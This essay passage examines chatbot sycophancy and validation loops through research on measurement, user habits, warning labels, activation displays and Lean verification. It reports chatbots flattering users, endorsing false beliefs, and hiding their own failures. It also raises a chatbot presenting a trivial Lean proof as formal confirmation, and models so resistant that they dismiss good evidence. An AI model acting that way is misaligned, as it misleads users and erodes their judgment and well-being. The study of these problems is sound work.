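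In the experiments, sycophancy increased GPT-4o mini's error by 9.7 points where the model had already moved too far, and reduced it by 10.4 points where the model hadn't moved far enough. Across all the questions, the error fell by 1.2 points, so from the average alone, sycophancy would have seemed to have little effect.

Since this measure needs no answer key, it also works for moral questions and other disputed subjects. But it checks only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model that started from absurd assumptions could still pass. Atwell and colleagues tested isolated questions, not long conversations.

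In principle, researchers could apply the same idea to the user if they knew how confident the user was before and after each reply and how much evidence the reply contained. In the piano teacher's conversation, the remark about sleep might justify a little more confidence in her idea, but the plan, the workbook and the letter don't justify any increase.

### What a log leaves out

A chat log doesn't contain users' confidence ratings. The labels in *The Dynamics of Delusion* describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. A user may be exaggerating when they type "this changes everything", or may be completely convinced and type only "ok, next step".

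Logs are even weaker evidence of understanding. Two people might send identical messages thanking a chatbot for explaining fractions, even if only one of them could now add a third and a quarter. The logs would show the difference only if the chatbot set them a problem or asked them to explain the method, as the explain-back chatbot did in the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues. Researchers could instead give consenting users a short test and compare the results with their logs.

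Privacy limits how much anyone can learn from the logs. For *DelusionEval*, software removed names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. They couldn't do this reliably for much longer stretches of conversation, so they didn't release those. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the findings about long histories, which are the findings most relevant to loops.

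The statistical model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* needs only yes-or-no labels, so a company could share those without sharing any text. A program would still have to process people's private messages to produce the labels. *The Dynamics of Delusion* warns against using its labels to diagnose people, screen the population or restrict accounts. Religious and figurative statements are especially easy to mislabel, and someone could use the labels to find and exploit vulnerable users.

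## What interrupts a loop?

After someone spots a loop in a log, the user or the company still has to act to interrupt it. The company can change what appears on the screen or change the model.

### Four moments for the user

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues identify four moments when a user could interrupt the loop, and propose simple rules for each. The table gives one rule per moment.

| Moment | What the user notices | Rule |
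|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The task could have real consequences | Decide whether the chatbot is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner |
| While confidence forms | A reply feels unusually smooth or convincing | Ask for the strongest counterargument |
| When drift shows | The same question keeps returning in new words | Pause, or ask for alternatives |
| Before acting | Checking no longer seems necessary | Make one independent check, in proportion to the stakes |

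The rule about counterarguments works only if the user notices a feeling that, in a validation loop, seems like a sign of progress. The rule about repeated questions is easier to follow because it only requires counting. Brooks could have counted his requests for a reality check even while he believed the answers, and with a limit of three he would have stopped long before the fiftieth.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues haven't tested these rules. They call for experiments on whether such habits improve calibration and whether the benefit lasts with repeated use. They also suggest adding a rule to the chatbot's standing instructions so that it plays devil's advocate without being asked each time. This saves the user effort but also makes them depend on the chatbot for the check.

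Some evidence suggests that counterarguments work. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbots that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version did. Another version worked about as well with half as many words. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence did clearly worse. A user who wants a useful objection would do better to ask for facts, since a sterner tone alone would probably add little.

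In those experiments the researchers told the chatbot what to argue against, whereas a user in a loop has to think of asking it to do so. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also reports that such conversations build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. Some people also reject the correction. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* kept a mistaken theory about a technical problem after the less sycophantic chatbot contradicted it, then rated that chatbot's reliability as low.

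Users can also change how they phrase a message. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same content as questions and as statements. Questions drew almost no sycophancy, and the rate was 24 percentage points higher for statements, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Ask Don't Tell*. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement.

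The researchers tested single messages, and phrasing a message as a question may have less effect in a long conversation. Brooks asked whether he sounded crazy, but the chat already contained an evening of praise for his theory. In her third message, the piano teacher asked whether her plan would work for other instruments, so she was already assuming that it worked for the piano.

### Checks from outside the conversation

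When a user asks another question in the same chat, the model's input still includes the idea, its new name and all the earlier approval. A check is more useful if its result depends more on whether the idea is true and less on what the user and the chatbot have already said.

Starting a new chat with memory switched off removes the history, but not the user's phrasing or whatever tendency to agree the model acquired in training. Switching to a different company's model also removes the first model's quirks, but the two may share many faults. For example, the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested all favoured the user's leaning. Brooks did both when he went to Gemini, but got a useful answer only when he asked a neutral question.

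A prediction that could fail is a much stronger check. The piano teacher could sort her eighteen pupils into nine pairs of similar age and level, and toss a coin for each pair to decide who practises in the evening. Beforehand, she would write down her prediction that the evening pupil will make fewer mistakes in at least seven pairs. A colleague who doesn't know who practised when would count the mistakes.

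If the time of day makes no difference, her prediction has a 9% chance of coming true. If evening practice is good enough to win 80% of such pairs, the chance is 74%. By Bayes' rule, the result changes the odds that evening practice is this good, rather than useless, as follows:

prediction succeeds: odds × (0.74 ÷ 0.09) = odds × 8.2

prediction fails: odds × (0.26 ÷ 0.91) = odds × 0.29

If she began 20% sure, she would end up 67% sure after a success and 7% sure after a failure. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot's "yes, this is real" multiplied the odds by only 1.12. The trial is stronger evidence because the pupils' mistakes don't depend on what she hopes.

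An expert can often do even better, by recognising a known error in minutes. But experts have little time for strangers, and nearly all the experts Brooks wrote to ignored him. He had sent them a theory that covered subjects from encryption to messages from space. A single precise claim might have had a better chance of an answer, because it would have been quicker to refute.

### When the discovery could be real

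In May 2025 a mathematician could dismiss almost any amateur's claim to have made a major discovery with a chatbot. Such claims are now harder to dismiss on sight. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

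These results differ from chronoarithmics in ways an outsider can check. Mathematicians had already stated the problems, so they knew what would count as a solution. The model could also fail, and usually did. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. ChatGPT never reported such a failure to Brooks.

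Checking continued after the release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

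About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn papers had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a well-written argument, but Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow.

Lean checks the statement in the code, so someone still has to confirm that it is the statement the author cares about. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The example is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code don't state the paper's main theorem in that code, and OpenAI never claimed that they did.

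This gap could mislead someone in a validation loop. A chatbot could write a Lean file that proves something trivial and then tell the user that their theory has passed a formal check, much as ChatGPT wrote the Python programs that impressed Brooks. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. A mathematician can judge whether the formal statement matches the paper, but Brooks would have needed someone else to read the statement.

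Even so, trying to use Lean would have been informative, because Brooks would have had to state exactly what chronoarithmics claimed. "Numbers change over time" is too vague to prove or disprove. The piano teacher's idea is clear enough to test, but not with a proof checker, because it is about how children remember music.

### Showing users how the chatbot is changing

A chat window could show when the model's behaviour shifts. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents such a display, built for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

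As a language model processes text, it turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the model answer questions under instructions to be sycophantic, then under instructions to be honest. Subtracting the average activations of the honest answers from those of the sycophantic ones gave a direction, *v*. During a chat, the program took the activations at the end of the user's message, *a*, and measured how far they pointed in that direction:

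score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The researchers did the same for empathy, toxicity, romance, sophistication and a robotic manner. A coloured wheel beside the chat showed the scores, a chart tracked one trait from turn to turn, and after each message a notice flagged the largest change.

In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute chats, the first without a display. During the second, 81 people again saw no display, 85 saw a wheel that never changed, and 80 saw the full display with updates. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after each chat, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the scores.

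Talking to the chatbot without a display didn't reduce people's errors. For an ordinary assistant, the average error went from 0.57 before the first chat to 0.63 after it, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second chat, errors were 0.36 standard deviations smaller among people with either display than among people without one. They were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing display than with the fixed one (p = .037). Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

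Some people didn't use the display. One participant looked at it but said "it didn't sway my behavior", because they could judge the chatbot's honesty and toxicity by reading its replies. They gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, though its empathy score was negative on every turn.

Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but the participant may have been right. The researchers had checked the scores against the trait levels they requested in the model's instructions, not against how people read the replies in these chats. If the replies really were kind, the participant's judgment was more accurate than the score. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people learning to agree with the display.

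The display also seems weakest on sycophancy, the trait that matters most here. In simulated chats, messages written to draw out sycophancy raised the assistant's sycophancy score by an average of only 0.06, whereas messages written to draw out empathy raised its empathy score by 0.66. Even a perfect display would describe only the chatbot, so the piano teacher could learn that her chatbot had become sycophantic and still not know whether evening practice helps.

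### Warnings and break reminders

A warning is much simpler to build. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or that such validation had also harmed people's relationships and well-being.

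The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two more explicit banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot by up to 0.18 standard deviations and made them less likely to want to use it again. But these people still felt almost as much in the right as those who saw no banner, and were no more willing to make amends. They also felt just as understood by the chatbot, and feeling understood may be how the flattery affects people.

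A small benefit remains possible. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and the plausible range for both explicit labels' effect on feeling in the right extended to about 0.2. Still, the result fits the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings didn't help either. The simulated users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, however, did benefit from knowing about sycophancy.

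OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) describes them as "gentle reminders" of how long a person has been using the service. OpenAI announced them without any measurement of their effect.

A break may help a tired person think again, but Brooks went back to the same idea each day after sleeping. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), OpenAI measures success by return visits rather than session length. This measure gives the company less reason to prolong a conversation, but it doesn't distinguish a satisfied user from one in a validation loop, because both keep coming back.

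### What developers have changed

Newer models do better on several tests. When Moore and colleagues replayed troubled conversations, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies far less often than GPT-4o. AISI found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests compare whole models, so they can't show which change in training made the difference.

Companies also publish rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. Only tests can show how often a model follows such a rule. Dubois and colleagues found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy substantially more than instructing it not to be sycophantic. The rewording worked best when a separate model did it, perhaps because the answering model then received only the question, with no sign of the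 user's confidence. In a long chat, the earlier messages would still reveal how sure the user was.

Sycophancy is harder to train out of a model than other faults, because the model has to replace agreement with a correct answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines a method in which developers train a model on prompts that openly ask for a fault, so that the fault won't appear when nobody asks for it. The method had shown promise against other faults, but it rarely produced a real correction on arithmetic problems where the user made a false claim.

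Developers also have a commercial reason for caution, since people in experiments have rated more accurate chatbots as less satisfying.

### When the chatbot doubts too much

A model that never changed its answer would avoid sycophancy, but it would also be of little use. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreeing with a mistaken user is one case of a model's broader and mostly useful tendency to revise its answers in light of new information.

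Researchers gave four models factual questions along with a wrong answer that somebody endorsed. The models followed a credible outside source much more often than they followed the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, which suggests the models weren't just producing what would please the user.

The researchers then added questions that a model had got wrong, with an endorsement of the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% of the time versus 78%), but it also rarely adopted an answer endorsed by a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook (27% versus 98%). Similarly, instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources.

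These rates don't show which model would be right more often. The endorsed answer was correct for half the questions, so a model would score 50% whether it always accepted that answer or never did. Outside the test, a good textbook is right far more than half the time, so ignoring it would lead to more errors.

If the piano teacher reported that evening practice did better in eight of the nine pairs in her trial, a chatbot that had learned to resist users might dismiss her results as more wishful thinking. This isn't inevitable, because no model in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues rejected good evidence. But a developer who measured only sycophancy wouldn't notice a chatbot that did.

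A chatbot can also mistake enthusiasm for illness. With the hypothetical detector described earlier, only about one in twelve flagged conversations was really a loop. If the chatbot suggested seeing a doctor after every flag, about eleven in twelve users who got that advice would not be in a loop. Some would be offended, and others might hide their ideas from the next person who could have helped.

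Withdrawing approval can also hurt users. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study compared ChatGPT's validation to an established psychotherapy technique. Others lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence was based on flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could help people reason through a situation by asking questions before validating their view of it. When the piano teacher first described her evening pupils, the chatbot could have asked whether they were older than her other pupils, or what result would change her mind. It could have asked either question without deciding whether she was ill or her idea was wrong.
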